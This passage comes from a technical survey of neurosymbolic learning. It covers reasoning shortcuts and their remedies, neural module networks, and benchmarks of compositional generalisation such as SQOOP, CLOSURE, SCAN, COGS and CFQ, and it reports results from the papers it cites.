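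In the visual version, the given digits were handwritten images, and an ordinary image network passed its readings to the SATNet layer. This system solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, close to the ceiling of about 75%. The ceiling exists because a puzzle shows about 36 digits on average, and a reader that gets 99.2% of digits right reads all 36 correctly only about three times in four. SATNet seemed to have learned both what the digits look like and how Sudoku works, using only pictures of puzzles and their solutions.

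In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found that the training signal also included labels for the digit images. The target for each puzzle was the complete board, including the cells given as images. For those cells, the SATNet layer passes its input straight through to its output. The loss therefore compared the image network's reading of each given digit with the correct digit, which is ordinary supervised training for digit recognition. When they removed the given cells from the target, the system solved 0% of the visual puzzles.

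Without the leak, SATNet could still learn Sudoku's constraints from symbols. Marconato and colleagues count this case among the early examples of reasoning shortcuts, although its failure on images was more basic, since it did not produce correct answers. Learning the rules as well as the concepts makes the problem harder, because wrong rules can compensate for misread inputs.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system without restoring the leak. They first trained a network without labels to group similar digit images. The system then had to learn only which group stood for which digit, and the blank cells carried enough information for that. This restored SATNet's earlier accuracy. Adding a proofreading step, which corrects mistakes in the board before SATNet solves it, raised accuracy further. The repair works because handwritten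 digits fall into clear visual groups, which not all concepts do.

### Labels, extra tasks and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts, but labelling a few thoroughly may not be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition with a restricted set of digit pairs in training. They measured each system's digit recognition by its F1 score, averaged over the ten digits, where 1 is perfect.

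| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Redrawing the images | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encouraging use of all ten digits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| These three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A prototype is the average position of a concept's labelled examples in the network's internal space. The system classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. If "1" and "2" are the only candidates, and the image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "1" and 3 from the prototype for "2", the probability of "1" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88. To learn the swap in the digit example, the network would have to place images of a 1 closer to the prototype for "2" than to the prototype for "1".

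The labels alone did not produce the gain. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also gave ordinary networks the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, before training them with the rules. Those networks read between 33% and 64% of the digits correctly, compared with 95–98% for networks with prototypes. On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, ordinary networks did almost as well as those with prototypes. On the same task, the F1 score for DeepProbLog with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

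Real driving images were much harder. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16, but the scores varied by about 0.15 between runs. Marconato and colleagues conclude that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevent all shortcuts on this task.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) later combined prototypes with a search over valid solutions. Its method stores symbol combinations that satisfy the rules, scores them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best ones. In one test on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, each board was labelled only as valid or invalid. With one labelled image per digit, the system read 99% of the digits correctly, while an earlier search method without prototypes read 32%. The system was given the rules, so its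 task was easier than SATNet's.

Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts, because a reading has to satisfy all of them. Suppose the labels in the digit example include the product as well as the sum. The pair 1 and 4 now has sum 5 and product 4, which only those two digits can produce, but the network can still swap them. The same is true of 2 and 3, so 4 of the 16 readings remain. Adding a third label for whether the first digit is larger leaves only the correct reading.

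Adding the product does not remove every shortcut in a similar example with the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly say that it does. They are right more generally that a second task helps only if it distinguishes symbols that the first one treats alike. They report that training on several tasks has removed all shortcuts in variants of digit addition, but that nobody has evaluated it on the driving task.

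### Showing the ambiguity instead of removing it

If nobody can label the concepts or change the task, a system can at least indicate which of its concepts are uncertain. BEARS, a 2024 method, trains several networks on the same labels, with a loss term that pushes them towards different concept predictions, and then averages those predictions. In the digit example, four networks might classify an image of a 1 as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each would still give the right sum, but their average would assign 25% to each digit. If the training set also contained pairs of zeros labelled 0, all four networks would have to classify 0 correctly, and the average would stay certain about it.

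According to Marconato and colleagues, ensembles of 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. A person can also use the averages to label the most uncertain concepts first. This takes fewer labels than choosing by the uncertainty of a single network, which is often overconfident.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which reveal symbols one after another, can also express such ambiguity with a single network. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ensembles on tasks whose rules came from an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations. The ensembles classified more concepts correctly, while the diffusion model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but neither approach supplies the information that the labels lack.

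### A remedy within the logic

Another approach is to change how the network is given the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) write the whole logic program as a matrix, with one row per rule and separate columns for each statement and its negation. They turn each constraint into a rule whose conclusion signals a violation, and training pushes the value of that conclusion towards 0.

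In one test, the system got no labels for images of 6s and had to learn the digit from the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to "looks like a 9 upside down" and 0.1 to "is a 6". The alarm should sound if the first is true and the second is false. The first is 0.2 away from true and the second is 0.1 away from false. The method adds these distances and subtracts the total from 1, so the alarm is 0.7 and the loss is −log(1 − 0.7) = 1.20.

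A network can also satisfy the rule by never reporting a 9, which makes the rule's condition false. The table shows the percentage of hidden digits that each system recognised on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. In the second pair of columns, the hidden digit was 9 and the rule was reversed. NeurASP combines a neural network with a logic solver, and DeepStochLog is a grammar-based system related to DeepProbLog.

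| System | 6 hidden, MNIST | 6 hidden, USPS | 9 hidden, MNIST | 9 hidden, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 92.3 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 19.4 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 10.7 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 7.8 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepProbLog, NeurASP, semantic loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix method clearly beat most of the others, but DeepStochLog, from 2022, did better in three of the four tests. Takemura and Inoue attribute their success to an encoding that forces the network to commit to a definite classification. Their formula doesn't require this, because the loss is already 0 when the condition and the conclusion both have a value of 0.5. The formula is the Łukasiewicz version of "if", which pushes the condition's value down as strongly as it pushes the conclusion's value up, so the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

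They also tested whether extra rules remove shortcuts, using the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums fix the readings of 0 and 1 but allow three readings of the other digits. The matrix method and NeurASP both scored 41.1%, about the share of 0s and 1s among the test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP then scored 97.4%, but the matrix method scored only 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Those two sums ruled out no further readings, so the matrix method's earlier errors came from training, not from ambiguous rules.

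DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in every version of this test. Any reading of the digits that fits the sums must get the 0s right, and 0s make up about a fifth of the images. DeepProbLog's failure therefore looks like a problem with training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how prone probabilistic logic is to shortcuts.

### Does reading correctly bring correct reasoning?

Even a network with the right concepts may not be able to combine them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this with images of logic puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared three systems based on Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy truth values:

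- The "grounding-only" system goes from the image to the complete solution in one step.
- The full system, called iLTN, starts with a probability for each digit in each cell and improves these probabilities step by step. At each step it measures how badly they break the rules, adjusts them to reduce the violation, and moves towards definite digits. Training compares the result of every step with the correct solution.
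- The "reasoning-only" system works in the same way but receives the digits as symbols.

The first two systems both learned to read about 95% of the training digits correctly. Each was then tested on three kinds of unfamiliar puzzle without further training.

| What was new | Grounding-only, puzzles solved | Full system, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
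| Arithmetic rules from KenKen, after training on Sudoku's rule that digits must differ | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need long deductions, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

These differences are large even though each test had only about 50 puzzles. Reading digits well did not enable the grounding-only system to solve new kinds of puzzle. Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the grounding-only system lacked both the step-by-step training signal and the ability to work in steps. A fairer comparison would give it the same repeated steps and change only the loss. The grounding-only system was also trained on complete solutions, so it was never trained on reading alone.

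Both systems scored close to zero at classifying the new digits, 5 to 9. The full system still gave different digits different internal vectors, which is enough to check that no digit repeats in a row. It could therefore satisfy Sudoku's constraints without identifying the digits, much as the swapped network at the start of this section could add up to 5.

The reasoning-only system did worse than the full one, although it never had to read an image. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the constraints, compared with 0.76 for the full system, and solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50. Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain readings from images act as useful noise in training and make the learned reasoning more robust. They did not test this explanation, for example by adding noise to the symbols.

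## Do networks built from modules handle new combinations?

Shahid and Rothe's experiments with picture puzzles showed that a network can read its input well and still fail to combine what it reads in new ways. In a neural module network (NMN), a program does the combining by connecting small trained networks, called modules, differently for each question, much as an NTP builds its network out of OR and AND steps. The layout is the plan of which modules to use and how to connect them. If every module learned exactly one skill, a new combination of familiar parts would need only a new layout. In practice, how well an NMN handles new combinations depends largely on where the layout comes from and what the modules actually learn.

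### A new network for every question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, answered questions about pictures. One of their questions about coloured shapes is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A standard grammar parser, which works out how the words of a sentence depend on each other, reduces it to is(red, above(circle)). Fixed rules then turn this expression into a layout. With the module names that Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) used in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, the layout is:

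exists(and(find[red], relate[above](find[circle])))

Suppose the picture has four regions, with a red square at the top left, a blue triangle at the top right, a green circle at the bottom left and a red triangle at the bottom right. Most modules produce an attention map, which here is a list of four weights, one per region in that order.

1. The module find[red] gives (0.48, 0.02, 0.02, 0.48), because two shapes are red.
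2. The module find[circle] gives (0.02, 0.02, 0.94, 0.02).
3. The module relate[above] takes the circle's map and moves the weight to the region above it, which gives (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02).
4. The "and" module multiplies the maps for "red" and "above a circle" region by region. The top left gets 0.48 × 0.94 = 0.45, and every other region gets 0.01 or less.
5. The exists module takes the largest weight, 0.45, and converts it into probabilities for "yes" and "no".

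If the square were green, find[red] would put nearly all its weight on the triangle at the bottom right. The largest product would then be 0.02, and a trained exists module should output "no". For questions such as "What colour is the bird?", the network ends instead in a describe module, which averages the picture's features over the attended region and selects an answer.

The modules share their weights across questions. The find module has one set of weights for all words and a vector for each word, so every question about something red trains the same find[red]. Training uses only pictures, questions and correct answers, with no examples of what find[red] should pick out. Andreas and colleagues expected it to learn to look for red things because it has to be useful in many different layouts.

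On SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about 15,616 simple pictures, the neural module network (NMN) answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a network that read the question as a sequence of words and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. After training only on questions that need at most five modules, the NMN answered 89.7% of six-module questions correctly, slightly more than the 85.2% it scored on them after training on every length. This is a modest form of length generalisation, since the test questions needed only one more module than the longest training questions.

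### Learning the layout

The parser was the weak part of the system. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses of questions about photographs by hand. The parser handled 80–90% of simple questions correctly but often made mistakes on complicated ones. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), which leaves out the work day.

The 2016 version uses the parser only to propose several layouts and trains a small network to choose among them. The choice is all-or-nothing, so no gradient can pass through it, and the system instead uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that tries a choice and adjusts its probability according to the result. It samples one layout, runs the network, and changes the layout's score in proportion to the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The score falls slightly if that probability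 is 0.9, whose logarithm is −0.11, and about 22 times as much if it is 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.30. Layouts that lead to good answers therefore gradually become more likely to be chosen. This needed no examples of correct layouts, but accuracy on a large collection of questions about photographs rose only from 58.7% to 59.4%.

Later versions replaced the parser with a recurrent network that wrote the whole layout, one module at a time. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders with long generated questions, each paired with its true program. The layout writer first learned to imitate layouts derived from these programs, then explored with reinforcement learning, and the system scored 83.7%. When it learned layouts from scratch, without imitation, it scored 69.0%, about the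 same as a good network without modules (68.5%).

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* why searching from scratch is hard. The layout writer has to produce the right program before the modules work, and the modules have to learn their functions from programs that may be wrong. They measured how many correct programs are needed to overcome this. Their system answered 88.6% of CLEVR questions correctly with 9,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000, and 96.9% with all 700,000. Crowd workers scored 92.6%. CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 is at most 4% of them, which shows that the writer did more than memorise.

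But it did not generalise to longer programs. After training on short questions, the system scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones, while a network without modules scored 64.3% on the long ones. The layout writer had learned to stop early. For one question that needed a 20-step program, it wrote a 15-step program that answered a different question. Further training on long questions, without their programs, raised the system's score on long questions to 77.8%.

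### SQOOP and the shape of the layout

CLEVR accuracy depends on two skills, writing the layout and executing it. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, designed a test called SQOOP that isolates the second. Each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, for example whether A is above B. The two objects are different characters from the 26 letters and 10 digits, so the 4 relations give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

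The difficulty depends on how many partners each left-hand object has in training. In the hardest version it has one, so a network might see A on the left only with K on the right. Training then covers 36 × 4 = 144 questions, and the other 4,896 form the test. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners, and a control version allows all 35. Every version has a million training examples, or about 7,000 pictures per question in the hardest one, so a shortage of pictures can't explain a failure.

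Each picture contains five objects, always including the two in the question. Bahdanau and colleagues placed misleading objects in the pictures to stop networks from guessing. When the answer to "Is A above B?" is "no", the picture still shows A above some other object and some other object above B. A network therefore has to find A and B and compare their positions.

They built NMNs from exactly three modules, one for each object and one for the relation, and connected them in different ways:

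- In the tree, the modules for A and B each look at the picture separately, and the relation module receives both results.
- In the chain, the module for A looks at the picture and passes its result to the module for B, which passes its own result to the relation module.
- A third layout is the chain with the picture given to every module as an extra input.

They compared these with general-purpose networks that answer questions about pictures. FiLM uses the question to rescale the features inside an image network. MAC runs a fixed number of identical steps, and at each step it attends to selected words of the question and parts of the picture.

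The tree solved every version of SQOOP almost perfectly, including the one with a single partner per object. On that version, MAC made 13.7% errors on average and FiLM 34.7%. The chain scored barely above chance, although it had the same modules as the tree and learned the control version without difficulty. Five chains trained from different starting points hardly agreed on the test questions, so their answers to those questions were close to random. The chain with the extra picture input did about as well as the general-purpose networks.

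The difference comes from how the modules are connected. In a chain, the module for K receives only the output of its training partners' modules during training and can adapt to that output, so a new partner before it gives it unfamiliar input. In the tree, the module for K always receives the plain picture, so a new partner doesn't change its input. The relation module only has to compare two locations, whatever the objects are.

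MAC's error rate varied widely across its 15 runs. In 3 of them it was about 0.5%, and in those runs one of the network's steps had learned to focus on the left-hand object and another on the right-hand one. So general-purpose networks can find the compositional solution, but they usually don't on this task.

### Where learned structure fails

In these experiments a person supplied the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues next asked whether training could find it. They gave the system two possible layouts, the tree and the chain, and one adjustable number p, the probability of the tree. The probability of "yes" is then a weighted average:

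P(yes) = p × P(yes | tree) + (1 − p) × P(yes | chain)

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on new questions for two kinds of module. Residual modules have separate weights for every word. Find modules share their weights across words, and the word only rescales the features inside.

| Initial chance of the tree | Residual, 1 partner | Find, 1 partner | Residual, 18 partners | Find, 18 partners |
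|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Learning the layout worked when the tree started out likely, or when the training data were varied enough that the layout mattered less. With one partner and a 10% starting chance of the tree, the system stayed with the chain. Even 10% is generous, because this test has only two layouts, while the number of possible layouts on a realistic task grows exponentially with their size.

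The formula suggests a reason. The same modules serve both layouts, so at 10% they mostly learn to work as a chain. If both layouts eventually give the correct answer to a training question a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.99 whatever p is, and the gradient for p is zero. The tree's advantage would show only on new combinations, and the training set has none. Reasoning shortcuts persist for the same reason.

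In the table, the residual system that started at 50% had an error rate of only 1.6% with one partner, although its probability of the tree was still only 56% at the end. The weighted average may explain this too. If the tree gives the right answer a probability near 1 and the chain gives a wrong answer a probability near 1, the right answer still gets about 0.56 in the average and is chosen. The system would then choose the right answer with low confidence, which fits its loss, nine times that of the version that started at 90%.

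Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a fixed tree in which each module learned which words of the question to attend to. With one partner per object, this system had an average error rate of 27.2%. It generalised only when one module focused on the left-hand object and another on the right-hand one, and in many runs the modules attended to a mixture of both words. With two partners per object, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect and the other had a 26% error rate, while only 1 of 10 MAC runs succeeded. A little more variety in the data can therefore replace some of the built-in knowledge, but the learned structure was least reliable with one partner per object, where having the right structure mattered most.

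### How much should modules share?

In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) kept the correct layout fixed and varied how finely the work was divided. A network can use one module for everything, one for each narrow task, such as recognising red, or one for each group of related tasks, such as recognising colours. The choice can differ between the image encoder (the layers that first process the picture), the middle modules and the final classifier.

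The main test used handwritten digits in 10 shapes, 5 colours, 3 sizes and 3 brightness levels, for a total of 450 combinations. The systems were trained on a small share of these and tested on others. Those with a separate image encoder for each group did best on all four kinds of question, by as much as 15 percentage points. Those with a single encoder for everything, the design used in almost all earlier NMNs, did worst. Ten times as many training examples didn't help when the number of combinations stayed the same.

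D'Amario and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One possibility is that an encoder used only for colour questions doesn't need to represent shape, so it represents a colour the same way on any digit. Using a separate encoder for each colour works less well, perhaps because what one encoder learns about its colour can't help with another.

They also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object appeared with just one other object in training. Even with the tree, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 84% for find modules and from nearly 100% to 88.5% for residual modules. The success on the original SQOOP therefore relied partly on the varied background objects in its pictures.

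CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, tests new pairs of shape and colour. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and the test swaps the two sets of colours. The accuracy of an earlier system by Johnson and colleagues fell from 96.6% to 73.7% on this test. They point out that a network that never sees a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" means a colour and not a shape. Grouped image encoders raised the accuracy of the best existing neural module network from 73.2% to 77.3% on the new pairs, but lowered it from 98.0% to 94.4% on familiar ones. The groups were chosen by hand, and the network still answered only 52% of questions about an object's shape correctly.

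### Familiar phrases in new places

SQOOP questions all have the same form, so one layout works for all of them. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested new layouts. CLEVR questions use matching phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", and they also compare two objects, as in "does it have the same colour as the cylinder?", but they never do both in one question. CLOSURE contains seven tests of 3,600 questions each. Each test puts a matching phrase where CLEVR never has one, but anyone who understands the parts can answer the questions.

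The systems included FiLM, MAC and two kinds of NMN. In the older kind, from Johnson and colleagues, modules pass each other a full grid of features, which held 128 × 14 × 14 = 25,088 numbers in their network. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that such a wide channel lets modules adapt to their usual neighbours, and designed modules that pass on only a single vector. They also tested NS-VQA, which executes programs symbolically and exactly. To separate writing programs from running them, they ran each NMN with programs written by a trained network and again with the true programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven tests, in which the matching phrase appears in a comparison, after "or", or after "and".

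| System | Comparison | "Or" | "And" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| NS-VQA | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |
| Grid modules, written programs | 89.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Grid modules, true programs | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Vector modules, written programs | 95.3 | 64.9 | 32.5 |
| Vector modules, true programs | 98.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |

On ordinary CLEVR questions, systems like these score 97–99%. The NS-VQA results are the most informative because it executes programs exactly. Its program-writing network was trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions and their correct programs, yet it often wrote the wrong program for a new combination. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points for NS-VQA on the "or" test.

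Modular networks can also fail on new combinations. Even when given the true programs, the grid modules did worse on six of the seven tests than on comparable CLEVR questions. The vector modules nearly always matched their CLEVR accuracy, except on the "and" test. Further experiments suggest that reducing the grid to a vector helped, probably by narrowing the channel between modules. Grid modules had scored perfectly on SQOOP, and Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain the difference.

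Training on a few examples of the new combinations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions from each of the seven tests to the training data. Systems that use programs then reached their target accuracy on six tests. On the "and" test they barely improved unless they were also given the programs, because their search almost never found the right one. MAC, which needs no programs, improved on every test but often fell short of the target. It rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" test but reached only 80.7% on comparisons.

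### Do the modules do what their names say?

Andreas and colleagues hoped that find[dogs] would find dogs, but the training signal is only the final answer. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked this for photographs. The task was to say whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. "All the dogs are black", for example, has this layout:

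equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The modules choose among boxes that an object detector has drawn on the photographs. Subramanian and colleagues compared the modules' choices with the boxes that annotators had marked as correct for each step of 536 examples. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a module picks all the right boxes and no others. Because the detector's boxes are imperfect, the best possible score was 0.89. An NMN given the correct layouts answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, it correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, but its find module had missed a dog, in effect doing the work of both find and filter.

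This is a reasoning shortcut inside the network, and the design of the modules encourages it. Subramanian and colleagues identified two causes and a remedy for each:

- A powerful count module that can see the photographs can do the finding itself, so the find module has nothing left to learn. A simpler count module, which sees only the weights of the boxes, raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.28.
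- The vector for a word also carries information about its neighbours. In "eating llamas", find[llamas] can look for llamas that are eating, and it found none in a photograph full of llamas that weren't. Hiding the rest of the sentence from the module raised the score to 0.33.

Training find and filter beforehand on labelled boxes also helped. Together, all these changes reached 0.47, still only about half of what was possible, but they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

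On the photographs, the changes that made modules more faithful didn't help with new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues tested longer layouts, layouts with more filters and new pairings of modules, and the least faithful network tended to generalise best. On questions about text, the more faithful modules generalised better. The system was trained on questions that involve "maximum" and "greater than" and tested on questions about "minimum" and "less than". Extra training signals for the individual modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100. Those signals made the modules more faithful, but they also gave them information that the answers alone lacked, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

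### Language models that write the programs

The experiments so far suggest two bottlenecks: the layout writer can't generalize beyond its training programs, and the modules don't stick to their intended functions. From 2022, researchers tried to avoid both by having a language model write the program and separately trained vision systems execute it.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, a system in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 writes a program for each new instruction, given a few example instructions with hand-written programs. GPT-3 does not see the picture. The program can call 20 modules, including an object detector, a network that answers simple questions about pictures, and ordinary code for cropping and arithmetic. To find out whether a small truck is to the left or right of a group of people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the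 part of the picture to their left, and uses the question-answering network to check whether it shows a small truck. None of the parts needed further training. On GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg beat the question-answering network on its own by 2.7 points. On true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, it scored 62.4%, compared with about 70% for Subramanian and colleagues' trained networks.

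Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, produce ordinary Python. For a photograph of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the program does three things:

1. It calls a detector to find the muffins, and gets eight.
2. It calls the detector to find the children, and gets two.
3. It divides eight by two and returns 4.

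The same program works for any number of muffins because Python does the dividing, so no network had to learn it. Surís and colleagues say this guarantees "faithfulness by construction", which is true of the arithmetic and the logic. A detector can still miss a muffin, and Codex can still write a program for the wrong question, although a reader can see which step went wrong. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the vision-language network it uses for simple questions. The best system trained on GQA scored 72.1%.

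Much of that advantage may not come from the programs. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) found that ViperGPT's gains over BLIP-2 came from choosing a different set of modules for each task, and disappeared when every task used a more general set. ViperGPT also kept much of its performance without BLIP-2, or with BLIP-2 as its only module. On some benchmarks, breaking questions into smaller ones in plain English worked significantly better than doing so in code.

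GPT-3 and Codex are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well language models can write programs in 2026. Research has continued with newer models. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) is about synthesising a separate program for each input. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes VisProg programs, and the vision modules then train on the tasks those programs solve, starting with programs that call one vision module and working up to programs that call four. This brings back the joint training that VisProg had avoided, along with a risk that the older module networks ran into. When only the final answer is labelled, a detector can learn to compensate for another module's mistakes instead of detecting the objects it is named for.

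Evaluations of these systems also measure something different from SQOOP and CLOSURE. Bahdanau and colleagues knew exactly which combinations their networks had seen, but a language model has learned from a large part of the code on the internet, and nobody can list the combinations in it. When the model writes a correct program for an unusual question, it may have combined familiar parts in a new way, or it may have seen something very similar before.

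## Do networks without built-in structure handle new combinations?

Much of the success of neural module networks on new combinations comes from layouts that a person designed. An ordinary network, with no modules, rules or proof search, might also learn to recombine familiar parts with the right training. Researchers mostly test this by training networks from scratch on artificial data. Ordinary networks did poorly in the early tests.

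### "Jump" without "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and then a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. Words such as "and", "after", "twice" and "around" extend and combine these simple commands to give 20,910 in total, each with one correct action sequence.

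Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right, so it wasn't simply memorising whole commands.

The results changed when the researchers chose which commands to leave out of training. In one experiment, training included "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations but "jump" only on its own. On combined commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. When "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, the best network scored 90.3%. It did better because a left turn is also part of the answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had seen how left turns fit among other actions. In training, a jump was part of the answer only to "jump" itself. The network's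 vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but its vector for "jump" wasn't close to any others.

The training data may not have given the network any reason to treat "jump" like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combined commands with "jump". Adding eight raised the score to 38.3%, 16 to 77.8% and 32 to 88.4%. A learner with a rule for "twice" shouldn't need so many examples.

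SCAN also tests length generalisation. After training on commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network scored 20.8% on commands that need 24 to 48. Giving the network the correct output length raised this to 60.2%, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

### Sentences and database queries

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to real language by testing whether a network can turn English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and is the one who smiles in the event x₂. The training set has deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears in it only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

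Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read words in order, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relates all the words of its input to one another directly. All three scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences. On new combinations, the transformer scored 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%.

Nearly all of that came from familiar sentence structures with a word in a new place. When the structure was new, scores were at or near zero. For example, the training sentences used phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the networks failed on "The cake on the table burned". Showing each new word in 100 training sentences instead of one helped, but only on familiar structures. A transformer five times as large did no better.

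COGS relies on its designers' judgment of what counts as a new combination. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how new the combinations are. Its benchmark, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, many about films, each paired with a database query. If a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because its parts are familiar but their combination is new.

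A program builds every CFQ question by applying rules and records which rules it used together. Keysers and colleagues then look for a way to divide the questions so that single rules are about equally common in training and test, while combinations of rules differ as much as possible. They measure the difference as follows:

divergence = 1 − sum of p^α × q^(1−α)

Here p is the share of an item in training and q its share in the test, and the sum runs over all items. α is 0.5 for single rules and 0.1 for combinations. Suppose one combination makes up half of the test. If it also makes up half of the training data, it adds 0.5 to the sum. If it makes up only 1% of the training data, it still adds 0.34, but with α at 0.5 it would add 0.07. If it is absent from the training data, it adds nothing. So for combinations, the measure depends mostly on whether training contains them at all.

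Three networks trained on about 96,000 CFQ questions scored 97–99% when the questions were divided randomly into training and test sets, but 15–19% when they were divided so that the combinations in the two sets diverged most. Dividing SCAN the same way gave scores of 1–6%. Across many divisions, this divergence predicted accuracy much better than question length did.

### How the scores rose

Some failures came from the tests and the training recipes. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, identified three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores, so a score of zero on COGS doesn't prove that a network cannot work out what a sentence means. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, improved transformers' scores on tests of systematic generalisation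 with simple changes to the standard set-up.

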